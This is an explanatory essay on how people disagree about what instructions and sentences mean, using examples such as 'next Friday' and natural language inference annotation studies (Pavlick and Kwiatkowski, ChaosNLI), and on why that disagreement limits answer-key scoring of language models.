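# Human disagreement about what an instruction means, and the limit it sets on measuring language models

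## Why does scoring a model's reading of an instruction need a correct answer?

Language models are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that answer and increasingly carry out requests made in ordinary language. To measure how well a model understands requests, researchers give it a set of them and compare what it does with answers that people have marked as correct. This works when people agree about what each request means. Often they don't, and then a low score may be due to the model, the people who marked the answers, or the request itself.

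If someone writes "Book the room for next Friday" on Wednesday 7 October, some readers will book 9 October, two days away, and others 16 October. Neither group is being careless. According to *Schedulers stumble over what 'next' week means*, a 2022 language column in The Christian Science Monitor, people differ in where they start counting. Those who count from today choose the 9th, which also fits Merriam-Webster's definition of "next" as "immediately adjacent". Those who count from the current week choose the 16th, because they call the 9th "this Friday". The column says the later date is more likely to be meant in Scotland, Northern Ireland and much of the United States, and the nearer one in southern England, though speakers within a region also vary.

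Looking it up doesn't help much. Michigan Public (2017), an American broadcaster, took the same question from listeners and reported that usage guides treat "next" as ambiguous. The ambiguity arises only when the speaker names a day or month, and "the next day" and "next month" confuse nobody. Distance also seems to matter. In *See you next Tuesday*, a bachelor's essay at Lund University, Wohlin (2019) found that participants treated phrases like "next Tuesday" as most ambiguous when the nearer possible day was three or four days off and least ambiguous when it was one day off. A Wednesday request about a Friday, which is two days off, falls in between.

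A *reading* is one interpretation of a sentence or request, definite enough to act on, so the 9th and the 16th in the example are two readings. The *intended reading* is what the person who gave the instruction had in mind. The *literal reading* is what the words mean if the speaker's evident purpose is ignored. *Managing Uncertainty in Time Expressions for Virtual Assistants* (Rong, Brewer and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a literal reading, in which a user asks for a work reminder "this afternoon" and the assistant delivers it at 12pm, when the user is out at lunch. Noon may well count as afternoon by the clock, but no one would want the reminder then.

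*Ambiguity* means that the words allow two or more readings, as "next Friday" does. *Underspecification* means that the request leaves out a detail that the person acting on it must fill in. For example, the message about the room gives no hour or length for the booking. *Vagueness* means that a word's meaning is clear but its boundary is not, as with "short" or "recent". *An Empirical Study on Vague Deictic Temporal Adverbials* (2024) describes surveys in which speakers judged how well "recently", "just" and similar expressions fit various stretches of time. The aim was to represent their answers as matters of degree.

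*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) uses "ambiguous" more broadly, for any task that gives too little information to identify a unique interpretation, including tasks with missing details. The narrower use is worth keeping because the two cases call for different responses. If the hour is missing, there may be several good choices. If the date could be the 9th or the 16th, only one is right, and someone who doesn't ask may book the room for the wrong day.

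People have long worried that a machine will follow an instruction literally and miss its point. A common reply is that models read instructions more sensibly as their *scale* (the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training) increases, so the problem shrinks. This is an empirical claim and might be false. To test it, somebody has to give the same instructions to smaller and larger models and count how often each reads them sensibly, which requires deciding which readings are sensible.

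The decision is easy for the lunchtime reminder but harder for "next Friday", because nothing in the message shows which day serves the speaker's purpose. An assistant could attend closely to that purpose and still book the wrong day, so the difficulty has little to do with literal-mindedness.

### From a request to a score

Between a request and a number in a results table there are several steps, and someone makes a choice at each of them.

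1. Someone picks a request and writes it up as a test item, usually without much of what surrounded it. The item may include today's date. It will hardly ever include the speaker's home town, or the calendar she was looking at when she wrote.
2. The test's designer works out the candidate readings. A designer from Glasgow may never think of the 9th, and then the item goes into the test looking perfectly clear.
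3. *Annotators*, the people whom researchers pay or ask to label examples, choose among the readings. Many are crowd workers recruited online. As a UMass Amherst lecture from autumn 2025 describes the arrangement, many different people each do many different chunks of the work, and researchers typically know little about them unless they add surveys or qualification tests. For "next Friday", where the annotators come from is the first thing one would want to know.
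4. The designer turns their choices into an *answer key*, the set of labels that will count as correct, often by majority vote. If three annotators in five choose the 16th, the 16th goes into the key. The *label distribution*, meaning the share of annotators who chose each label (here 60 per cent and 40 per cent), usually drops out at this point.
5. The model receives the request and produces an output, and a person or another program matches the output to one of the readings. A date is easy to match. A reply such as "Do you mean the 9th or the 16th?" matches neither, though plenty of people would call it the best response available.
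6. The score is the share of items on which the output matches the key.

This procedure assumes that each item has a single correct response and that pooling people's ratings will recover it. Guerdan and colleagues call this the "gold label" assumption and propose a framework that does without it. The assumption is harmless for a request like "What is seven times eight?", but it gives strange results for the room booking. A model that books the 9th scores zero, the same as a model that books a Tuesday in March.

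It can also reverse a ranking. Two models might differ only in that one counts from today and the other from the current week. On a test full of "next Friday" requests, the first will score higher if most annotators live in London, and the second if most live in Glasgow, though neither model reads instructions more sensibly. If the second is larger, the Glasgow test will seem to show that larger models read instructions better.

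Any score depends on some standard of correctness, even when people rate each output directly as sensible or not, without an answer key. If an instruction could mean booking the 9th or the 16th, a rater who would have booked the 16th is likely to mark down a booking for the 9th. She is comparing it with her own answer, which nobody wrote down beforehand, so it helps to know which standard she used.

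### The inference task

Most of the evidence on how people differ in reading sentences comes from a related task called *natural language inference* (NLI). A person or a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and says whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), explained the task to their raters with the premise "A woman is on a beach with her feet in the water." This premise entails that she is outside, contradicts the hypothesis that she is in her living room, and is neutral on whether she has brown hair.

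The three labels look like terms from logic, and in formal semantics a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true. But researchers who build language systems have rarely tested against that definition. They have used a looser one from Dagan and colleagues (2006), in which a premise p entails a hypothesis h if "typically, a human reading p would infer that h is most likely true". Here the human is someone with an ordinary understanding of the language and ordinary background knowledge, so the right answer depends on what people would conclude. In practice, according to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, researchers find this out by asking several people and looking for a consensus, for instance by majority vote.

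Textual entailment is by far the most studied case of people judging what a sentence conveys. In *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), Korman, Mack and colleagues counted more than 3,000 articles on the subject since 2004. Some of the datasets contain hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs, and many pairs were labeled independently by several people, which makes disagreement visible.

People disagree even about very plain sentences. In a lecture, de Marneffe (2025) used a premise about a park that opened in 1935 and received Corbett's name after India became independent. The hypothesis is "The park used to be named after Corbett." A reader can defend labelling the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment fits because the park did bear the name at some past time. Contradiction fits because "used to be" suggests that the park no longer has the name, while the premise reads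 as though it still does. A reader who notices that the premise doesn't give the present name may choose neutral. When annotators give one item different labels for valid reasons rather than by mistake, researchers call it *human label variation*, a term that de Marneffe credits to Plank (2022).

The room booking is easy to turn into an NLI item. The premise is "On Wednesday 7 October Ana wrote, 'Book the room for next Friday'", and the hypothesis is "Ana wants the room on 9 October." Someone who takes "next Friday" to mean the first Friday after that Wednesday answers entailment, someone who takes it to mean the Friday of the following week answers contradiction, and someone who sees both possibilities answers neutral.

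That third answer marks the biggest difference between judging a sentence and carrying out an instruction. An annotator who sees that the text leaves a matter open can label it "neutral", but the person who receives Ana's message must book the room for a particular day or ask her which day she meant. A premise in an NLI dataset is also often a caption or a line from a newspaper, with no particular person waiting on the result, while an instruction comes from someone who has a purpose and is worse off if the reader guesses wrong. NLI findings therefore bear on how far people agree about what words convey, and less directly on what a reader should do when people disagree.

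### Three standards of correctness

When researchers call one reading of a request correct, they may mean any of at least three things, and they seldom say which in the answer key.

They may mean that it is the reading the speaker intended. Ana presumably had a day in mind. If it was the 9th, a booking for the 16th leaves her without a room, however many people would have made the same booking. Under this standard there is a right answer, but the annotators can't check what she meant, because they have only her words and whatever context the designer left in. If she meant the 9th and all five choose the 16th, the answer key is wrong, and adding more annotators won't correct it. Only Ana can, by answering a question or by moving the booking afterwards.

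They may instead mean the reading most people give the words. That is a fact about readers, so a survey can establish it, and here more annotators do help. If 80 per cent of readers choose the 16th, then the 16th is correct, and if Ana wanted the 9th, she worded her request badly. But if readers split evenly, there is no correct answer. A vote among five annotators will still produce a majority, because five is an odd number, but which date wins will depend on which annotators happened to take part.

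This standard also has to specify a population. Most readers in Glasgow may well interpret an instruction differently from most readers in London, in which case "most readers" has no settled meaning unless we say where. Korman and colleagues found the same difficulty in NLI. New Zealanders will generally say that "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails that he is from New Zealand, because Tauranga is one of their larger cities, but most other people have never heard of it. Korman and colleagues propose defining entailment relative to a group of readers.

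The share of people who choose each reading can change even within one population. *Moving beyond Next Wednesday* (Feist and Duffy, 2015) describes an experiment in which McGlone and Harding (1998) told participants that a meeting planned for next Wednesday had "been moved forward two days" and asked for the new day, which could be Monday or Friday. Participants had first read sentences that described either people moving through time ("we passed the deadline two days ago") or time moving past people ("the deadline passed two days ago"), and they strongly tended to interpret the ambiguous sentence to match the description they had read. So the majority reading of an item can depend on what annotators have just read.

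The remaining possibility is that a written rule decides the answer. Ana's firm might have a handbook in which "next" with a weekday always means that day in the following calendar week. Then the 16th is correct because whoever wrote the handbook decided so. A different author, working from Merriam-Webster's definition, could have chosen the 9th. Under a rule, the correct answer no longer depends on how annotators divide, and those who choose the other date have made a mistake or haven't read the handbook.

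With only two possible dates, two of the standards will usually agree, but any standard can be the one that differs. If Ana, a Londoner, means the 9th and writes to colleagues in Glasgow, most of whom understand the 16th, the firm's handbook may prescribe either date. Ana could also mean the 16th, as her colleagues suppose, while the handbook prescribes the 9th.

The old worry about wishes, that a machine will miss what the speaker wanted, concerns the first standard. Answer keys, however, usually come from annotators who are not the speaker and cannot ask her, so they are evidence about the second. Most of the time this does no harm, because people usually say what they mean and others usually understand them. The two standards give different answers on items like "next Friday", and a good test of whether models read sensibly will include many such items.

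### Should a rule decide, or the reader?

Researchers argued over a version of this choice soon after the inference task appeared. In 2005 Zaenen and colleagues objected that the task's definition was too loose. They wanted it to limit how much world knowledge an annotator could use, and to separate kinds of inference that ordinary readers don't distinguish. These include entailment proper and implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it. Some implicatures come from particular words by convention, as "but" signals a contrast. Others arise in conversation, because a reader assumes the speaker is being helpful. Korman and colleagues give an example of the conversational kind: "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived." Nearly every reader will conclude that some passengers died. But the sentence would still be true if all of them had lived, so the conclusion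 does not follow by logic alone.

In his 2006 reply, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski summarise it, Manning opposed prescribing which inferences a text licenses. He wanted annotation tasks that feel natural to people without training, and systems that model the inferences people make in practical settings, including implicatures. The abstract of his talk *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006) describes the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that takes. A set of his lecture slides describes it as an intuitive notion of inference, "not strict logic". Both sides agreed that "inference" was a better name for the task than "entailment".

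Precise rules and natural judgments both have merits as ways to decide what a text entails, but precise rules can give results that nobody accepts. Under the strict logical definition, a self-contradictory text entails everything. Korman and colleagues point out that a text which both affirmed and denied that Oswego is New York's capital would therefore entail that El Paso is the capital of Texas. Natural judgments can include inferences that have nothing to do with what a sentence conveys. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" would probably infer, if it crossed her mind, that she is reading something. Readers can also miss entailments. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" surely entails that Charles has no morbid fear of bathing, though hardly any reader would think of it.

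To close that gap, Korman and colleagues replace what a typical reader *would* infer with what a typical reader *would be justified* in inferring. This handles the bath example, but it also means that a survey can no longer settle the answer. A survey can show what readers infer, but somebody has to judge whether they are justified in inferring it. That judgment is easy for clear sentences, but for "next Friday" the judge has to choose between the same two dates as everyone else.

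Rules and natural judgments also conflict less in practice than the dispute suggests, because a rule's author may simply write down the natural judgment. For example, under the annotation guidelines for the fifth round of the textual entailment challenges, a series of public contests for inference systems, a report of 30 deaths in a train accident near London does not entail "27 people died in a train accident", even though 30 deaths arithmetically include 27. Presumably the organisers took readers to understand "27" as "only 27", and they made that reading binding.

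No formal consensus emerged, but the large datasets of the next decade mostly relied on natural judgments rather than rigorous guidelines, as Manning had preferred. This seems the better choice for modelling how people understand each other, but it means a dissenting annotator can no longer be said to have misapplied a rule, because that annotator's judgment is part of what defines the correct answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that pooling judgments into one label is appropriate only if people all tend to resolve uncertainty by the same process, and Londoners and Glaswegians booking a room evidently don't.

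### Agreement beyond chance

To find out how far a set of annotators agree, the obvious first step is to count the items on which they chose the same label. The raw count flatters them, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time. An *agreement coefficient* corrects for that:

agreement coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, the two most common chance-corrected measures of agreement in this field, both equal 1 when agreement is full and 0 when it is no better than chance. They differ in how they estimate chance agreement and in what data they can handle.

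Suppose two annotators each label 100 requests of the "next Friday" type as meaning the nearer or the later day, and they agree on 80. If each chose the later day half the time, they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the items, and the coefficient would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each chose the later day 90 times instead, chance agreement would rise to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 80 agreements would give (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. The coefficient is so low in the second case because the annotators agreed only on requests they both labeled as the later day. Each labeled ten requests as the nearer day, but they chose ten different ones.

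A high agreement coefficient can hide disagreement on unclear requests, because it describes the whole set of items. Suppose 90 of 100 requests are clear and ten are not. Two annotators agree on all of the clear requests and half of the unclear ones, for a total of 95 agreements. If they use the two labels equally often, the coefficient is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, which most researchers would regard as excellent. Yet on the unclear requests, a tenth of the test, the annotators agree no more often than they would by chance.

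## How much do people disagree about what a sentence implies?

The large NLI datasets usually have at most five labels for each sentence pair, which is too few to show how a population divides. A three-to-two vote may come from a population that is evenly split, or from one that almost entirely agrees, if the sample happened to include two dissenters. Telling these cases apart takes many more labels per pair. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) collected 50 ratings per pair, and Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*

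### Fifty raters and a slider

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets. SNLI (Stanford NLI) takes its premises from image captions, and MNLI (MultiNLI) takes them from letters, fiction, telephone conversations and other genres. RTE2 consists mostly of newswire text labeled by researchers, JOCI targets common-sense inferences, and DNC tests particular linguistic phenomena. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used only sentences of 20 words or fewer and balanced the sample across the original labels, but they did not select pairs for being contested.

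The raters worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each pair, they rated how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise, on a slider that ran from "definitely not true" to "definitely true", with neutral in the middle. The slider's positions corresponded to numbers from −50 to 50, which the raters couldn't see. With a slider, a rater can show that she thinks a hypothesis is likely but not certain, whereas with three labels she would have to choose between entailment and neutral. The slider should therefore remove some of the disagreement that three labels cause.

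The study had 509 participants. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's, and 37 who had given fewer than 15 usable ratings. They then dropped every pair with fewer than 15 remaining ratings, which left 496 pairs with a mean of 39 ratings each. Removing people whose ratings correlate poorly with others' is risky in a study of disagreement, because it can also remove people who read sentences in an unusual but defensible way. The removals seem to have done no harm here, since the overall conclusions were the same when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski put the removed raters back. They also rescaled each person's ratings, because some people use the whole slider and others hardly leave the middle.

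### One bell curve or several?

If disagreement is only noise, each sentence pair has one true position on the slider, and the ratings should scatter around it in a bell curve with a single peak, though the curve may be wider for a hard pair. If the raters have divided between two readings, the ratings should cluster around two positions. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested which pattern better described the ratings for each pair.

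1. They set aside ten ratings at random.
2. They fitted a single bell curve to the remaining ratings, of which there were 29 on average.
3. They fitted a mixture of bell curves to the same ratings, with the fitting procedure free to choose how many curves to use, including just one.
4. They compared how probable each model made the ten ratings they had set aside.

They repeated this over ten random splits and averaged the results. Testing on ratings that were set aside makes the comparison fair. A mixture is more flexible than a single curve, so it can nearly always match the ratings it was fitted to at least as well. But if its second curve only captures chance variation in those ratings, it will predict new ones badly.

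Suppose 50 people rate the hypothesis "Ana wants the room on 9 October" after reading her message about next Friday. Thirty put the slider near 40 and twenty put it near −40. The average is 8, so a single bell curve fitted to the ratings peaks near "can't tell", where nobody put the slider. A mixture of two bell curves has one peak at 40 and a smaller one at −40. If each group spreads about ten points around its centre, a new rating at either centre is more than three times as probable under the mixture as under the single curve.

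The mixture had no advantage for most of the 496 pairs, so most pairs showed a single consensus. Where the two models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the new ratings better. In 20 per cent of the pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings (a weight above 0.2), but a third curve seldom mattered.

The pairs whose ratings had two clear peaks used ordinary language. Raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and about whether "confess that" implies that what is confessed is true. In a pair from SNLI, they seem to have disagreed about whether two descriptions could fit the same scene. All five datasets had pairs like these. RTE2 showed the least variation and JOCI the most.

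The 20 per cent is approximate, partly because the threshold of 0.2 is a choice and a lower one would count more pairs. Noise may also not follow a single bell curve. If most raters of a pair are careful and cluster tightly, while a quarter are inattentive and scatter widely around the same centre, two curves will predict new ratings better than one, even though nobody has a second reading in mind. Filtering should have removed the worst of these raters, and the published examples do have separate peaks, but some of the 20 per cent may be pairs like this.

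### Does more context settle the matter?

The raters saw these sentences without context, so they may have disagreed because they imagined different contexts. If so, giving them the same context should make them agree more.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this on sentences from Wikipedia. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word of the sentence with a related word, which could be a more general term, an opposite, or another member of the same category. Raters then judged the inference from the two words alone, the two full sentences, or a whole paragraph followed by the altered sentence.

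| What the raters saw | Variance of ratings | Gain from allowing several curves |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The variance rose significantly at each step. The last column shows how much better a mixture predicts new ratings than a single curve does, so it reflects multiple peaks more directly than the variance does. It rose from words to sentences, but the difference between sentences and paragraphs was not significant.

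In one example, raters who saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one may or may not imply the other. Among raters who read the full paragraph, which described boating on a particular canal and what people used the water for, one group leaned towards contradiction and a smaller group stayed near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people who see little text fall back on default interpretations that most of them share. With a longer text, people have more occasion to use general knowledge and guess what the writer means, and they share fewer conventions for doing that.

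Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also acknowledge a confound, which is that longer passages take more effort, and tired raters would produce a higher variance even if they all understood the text in the same way. They put more trust in the measure of multiple peaks, because inattentive raters should scatter at random rather than gather around a second position. By that measure, paragraphs showed no more disagreement than sentences. The safer conclusion is that context failed to reduce disagreement, and whether it increases disagreement remains open.

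Also, nobody had chosen this context to resolve a particular doubt. A note that Ana grew up in London would probably settle what "next Friday" means for many readers, while three more paragraphs about the catering would not.

A newer experiment gave annotators more evidence without giving them more text to read. SNLI's premises are image captions, so *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) could replace each caption with the photograph it described, for 225 pairs originally labelled neutral. The same five annotators judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph, which shows much that a caption leaves out. The photographs clearly gave people new information, since the majority label changed on 51 per cent of the pairs. Yet disagreement fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. The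 effort of reading is therefore unlikely to be the only reason why more evidence fails to reduce disagreement.

Riedler and colleagues also asked the annotators to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Confidence on the caption version averaged 5.39 when all five annotators agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. The drop is modest, and people on both sides of a split were mostly fairly sure of their answers. If the same is true of instructions, many readers of Ana's message will see no need to ask her which Friday she means.

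### A hundred labels for the contested pairs

Nie and colleagues used the three standard labels instead of a slider. They collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from the development sets of SNLI and MNLI, the portions that researchers use to check models while building them. They did the same for 1,532 items from a related task, in which people choose the more plausible of two explanations for how one event led to another. The full dataset, ChaosNLI, contains 464,500 labels.

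Researchers often spot careless annotators by comparing them with everyone else. Nie and colleagues wanted to measure the differences between people, so they tested annotators on separate items that almost nobody disputes. They collected 50 labels for each candidate item and kept it only if more than 95 per cent of the labels matched. For the NLI pairs, a new annotator had to get five of these items right to begin and then score at least 75 per cent on ten to twelve more. During the real work, about one item in ten was another check, and anyone who fell below 75 per cent or missed four in a row could not continue. About 40 per cent failed the entry test, and the later checks excluded another 14 per cent. Those who remained evidently understood the task, though doing well on easy items doesn't guarantee care on hard ones.

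One SNLI item describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and its hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Three of the original five annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral. The 100 new labels split evenly between the two. Both answers are defensible. Someone under a parachute is coming down safely, but "falling to safety" suggests an escape from danger, and this person may be gliding for pleasure.

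In another item a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." The original vote was again three to two for entailment. This time 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral, presumably because people also use headphones for other things.

Among the sentence pairs that Nie and colleagues relabeled, the new majority label differed from the old one on 24.97 per cent of the SNLI pairs and 31.77 per cent of the MNLI pairs.

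Much of this is to be expected when votes split three to two. Suppose 60 per cent of a population would choose entailment for some pair and 40 per cent neutral. Five randomly chosen people will vote three to two for entailment with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 0.35, and three to two for neutral with probability 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6², or about 0.23. So 40 per cent of the three-to-two votes on such pairs go to the less popular label. For any division between two labels, the share of three-to-two votes that go to the less popular label equals the minority's share of the population, so a three-to-two majority is no more reliable than the answer of one person picked at random.

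Chance probably doesn't fully explain the changes, because some labels gained at the expense of others. In SNLI, the number of pairs with a neutral majority rose from 677 to 813. In MNLI, it fell from 721 to 583, while the number with an entailment majority rose from 513 to 741. Nie and colleagues suspect that MNLI's mixture of genres contributed to the shift in MNLI, but leave the question to later work. The new annotators, who worked from different instructions, may also have drawn the line between "true" and "probably true" in a different place.

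The divisions were stable across groups of annotators. Nie and colleagues sampled 200 pairs from each of the two sets and had a separate group give each pair another 100 labels. They compared the two label distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. A guess that divides the votes equally among the three labels was 0.38 away from the first group's distributions for SNLI and 0.30 for MNLI. If the disagreements came from random slips by individual annotators, a second group would not have reproduced them so closely.

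### From the contested pairs to the whole dataset

For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues deliberately chose SNLI and MNLI pairs on which exactly three of the original five annotators had agreed. The sample is therefore not representative of either dataset, and a high rate of disagreement was to be expected. The pairs whose majority label changed make up 3.78 per cent of the full SNLI development set and 5.08 per cent of the full MNLI development set.

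*Selection Shapes the Boundary* (Choi, 2026) gives counts for the two development sets that show what share of the pairs are contested.

| Original vote of five annotators | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 5,479 (55%) | 5,759 (58%) |
| Four agree | 2,845 (28%) | 2,457 (25%) |
| Three agree (the source of ChaosNLI) | 1,507 (15%) | 1,599 (16%) |
| No majority | 155 (2%) | 185 (2%) |

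At least one person in five dissented on 45 per cent of the SNLI pairs and 42 per cent of the MNLI pairs, though many of those dissents may have been slips. Nobody collected 100 labels for the pairs outside the three-vote row, and some of their majorities would presumably change too with that many labels, so the figures of 3.78 and 5.08 per cent are better read as minimums.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's ratings suggest a much higher rate of change, but they are hard to compare. When they divided the slider into three equal parts, the most common answer differed from the dataset's label on 21 per cent of their SNLI pairs and 29 per cent of their MNLI pairs. However, they took these pairs from the training sets, where most labels come from one person. According to *OCNLI* (2020), a paper on a Chinese NLI dataset, only about a tenth of all SNLI and MNLI pairs received labels from anyone but the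 writer of the hypothesis. Dividing the slider into thirds will also have moved some answers into a different category.

People disagree somewhat even about pairs that the original five annotators labelled unanimously. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 such pairs from SNLI. They measured the spread of answers by *entropy*, which is 0 when everyone gives the same label, 1 when people divide evenly between two labels, and about 1.58 when they divide evenly among three. The average was 0.31 for these pairs, about the entropy of a 94 to 6 split, and 0.80 for the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, about that of a 76 to 24 split. So the original votes were informative, since the unanimous pairs drew much less disagreement than those in ChaosNLI.

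Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, reports an average entropy of 1.07 for the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. Entropy can't exceed 1 when people use only two labels, so on many of these pairs they used all three. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful." Twenty-five people chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Those who chose entailment presumably took "can be" as a hint that not all the offices are helpful.

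A test designer can't find the sentences people will disagree about by searching for logical words such as "not", "only" and "most", even though a reader has to work out what each of these words covers. Within ChaosNLI, Choi found somewhat more disagreement when the hypothesis contained such words, but they explained only a few per cent of the differences in disagreement between pairs, and the result was sensitive to errors in the program that identified them. When Choi repeated the analysis on the full development sets, the tendency disappeared and even reversed very slightly. A pattern observed in ChaosNLI may therefore not hold for ordinary sentence pairs.

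### Other annotators, other languages

Both large studies relied on Mechanical Turk, but annotators recruited elsewhere have disagreed too. For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) recruited 48 native English speakers through Surge AI. At least ten of them labeled each of 122 MNLI pairs and explained every label they chose. Their labels varied even on 12 pairs that the original annotators had labeled unanimously, and they gave legitimate reasons for labels other than the original one. Only six responses in the whole set came from an evident misreading. Jiang and colleagues caution that the label distribution for an item can shift when the annotators come from a different pool.

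The 2026 photograph experiment also used a new group of annotators. When they judged the captions, all five agreed on 47 per cent of the pairs, four agreed on 30 per cent, and at most three agreed on the remaining 23 per cent. That is slightly more disagreement than in SNLI as a whole, but the two sets are not strictly comparable because every pair in the experiment was originally labelled neutral.

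*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports lower agreement on two sets of MNLI pairs, each labeled by the same four people throughout. All four agreed on 44 per cent of the pairs in one set, VariErr, and on 22 per cent in the other, from Jiang and colleagues. Much of the difference from other studies again comes from how the pairs were selected. VariErr's pairs all come from ChaosNLI, and about half of Jiang and colleagues' pairs had no majority label to begin with.

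Hong and colleagues also compared individual annotators. On the same pairs in VariErr, one annotator chose neutral for nearly 60 per cent of her answers and another for 44 per cent. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses VariErr statistically and likewise attributes the disagreement largely to annotators' stable tendencies, not only to the difficulty of particular items. Such tendencies could sway a five-person vote, just as home region does with "next Friday".

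There is less evidence for languages other than English, and it rests on a few labels per pair. *OCNLI* reports that individual labels in its Chinese dataset matched the majority 87 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent in both SNLI and MNLI. So Chinese annotators seem to agree about as often as English-speaking ones. The measure overstates agreement in all three datasets, because each person's own label counts towards the majority it is compared with.

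New annotators don't have this advantage. For *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), four people who spoke both English and Burmese each relabeled 100 English pairs, and they matched the official labels on 67 to 77 per cent. Some of the gap may be due to reading in a second language. These comparisons measure only the overall rate of agreement, so it is unclear whether a pair that divides English speakers would also divide Burmese or Chinese speakers once translated.

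### How common is lasting disagreement?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski still provide the most direct estimate, which is that about one sentence pair in five has a second group of raters large enough to matter. They did not choose pairs for being contested, and including the second group in their model helped it predict ratings not used to fit it. The share depends on their threshold and on how far a second bell curve in the ratings indicates a second reading. The estimate comes from short English sentences in a sample balanced by label, so the share in everyday text could be different.

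ChaosNLI can't be used to estimate the share of pairs with lasting disagreement, because of how Nie and colleagues selected its pairs. In the development sets, 17 or 18 per cent of pairs had a majority of only three votes out of five, or no majority, but these aren't exactly the pairs with lasting disagreement. Some of them, like the woman with the headphones, were nearly settled once 100 people had answered. Other pairs look settled after five votes but aren't, because five randomly chosen annotators will agree unanimously or by four to one about 42 per cent of the time even when the population divides 60 to 40 between two labels.

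Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement in the two studies. People largely agree on most pairs but divide on a sizeable minority, and when a second hundred people labeled the contested pairs in ChaosNLI, they divided in nearly the same proportions as the first hundred. Collecting more labels for such a pair gives a better estimate of the proportions but doesn't bring the annotators closer to agreement.

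## How can a mistake be told apart from a second valid reading?

If one annotator in five says that Ana wants the room on the 9th, that annotator may be counting from today, as many Londoners would, or may have looked at the wrong week of the calendar. A test designer would want to keep the answer in the first case and discard it in the second, but the data look the same in both.

Vote counts don't reliably separate mistakes from valid readings, because many people can make the same mistake and only a few may notice a valid reading. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence, starting with the sentences that people disagree about.

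### Ten causes of disagreement

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined 450 pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and 60 MNLI pairs on which the original five annotators had no majority. They identified ten causes of disagreement and sorted them into three groups: uncertainty in what the sentences mean, gaps in the labelling guidelines, and annotator behaviour.

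Uncertainty in the sentences was the most common source of disagreement. In one pair, a speaker complains that a place isn't large enough, although about forty thousand people once squeezed into it. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of the original annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. Forty thousand is a lot of people, but perhaps not for a stadium, and "many" is vague enough to allow either answer.

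Guidelines can cause disagreement when they don't specify what an annotator should assume. In one premise, Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, built something for her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister". In the hypothesis, her husband held that post. The hypothesis is false if both sentences refer to the same prime minister, but undetermined if the two men could have served at different times. Of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators, 31 chose contradiction, 45 chose neutral and 24 chose entailment. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that annotators who choose entailment in such cases may have missed a detail, so disagreement on a single item can come from both a gap in the guidelines and inattention.

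Annotators also tend to choose entailment when the two sentences share most of their words. In one premise, something "sounds convincing" in the mouths of white townsfolk, and the hypothesis is that the townsfolk think it sounds convincing. Sixty-eight of 100 annotators chose entailment, though the premise doesn't specify who is convinced. Annotators sometimes overlook small additions too. When a hypothesis repeated a fact from the premise and added "said the report", 97 of 100 accepted it, although the premise mentioned no report. But only seven accepted a hypothesis that added "all year round" to a statement about hiring windsurfing equipment.

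Under a strict rule, those 97 people made a mistake because the premise doesn't support the whole hypothesis, but if the correct label is the one most people give, they were right by definition.

Jiang and de Marneffe noted causes of disagreement on the ChaosNLI pairs. About two thirds of these causes were in the sentences, a fifth in the guidelines and the rest in annotators' behaviour. One pair could have several causes. The pair about the park named after Corbett, on which 100 people split 36 to 34 to 30, has three: the wording "used to", the implicature of that wording, and guidelines that don't specify the date at which to judge the hypothesis.

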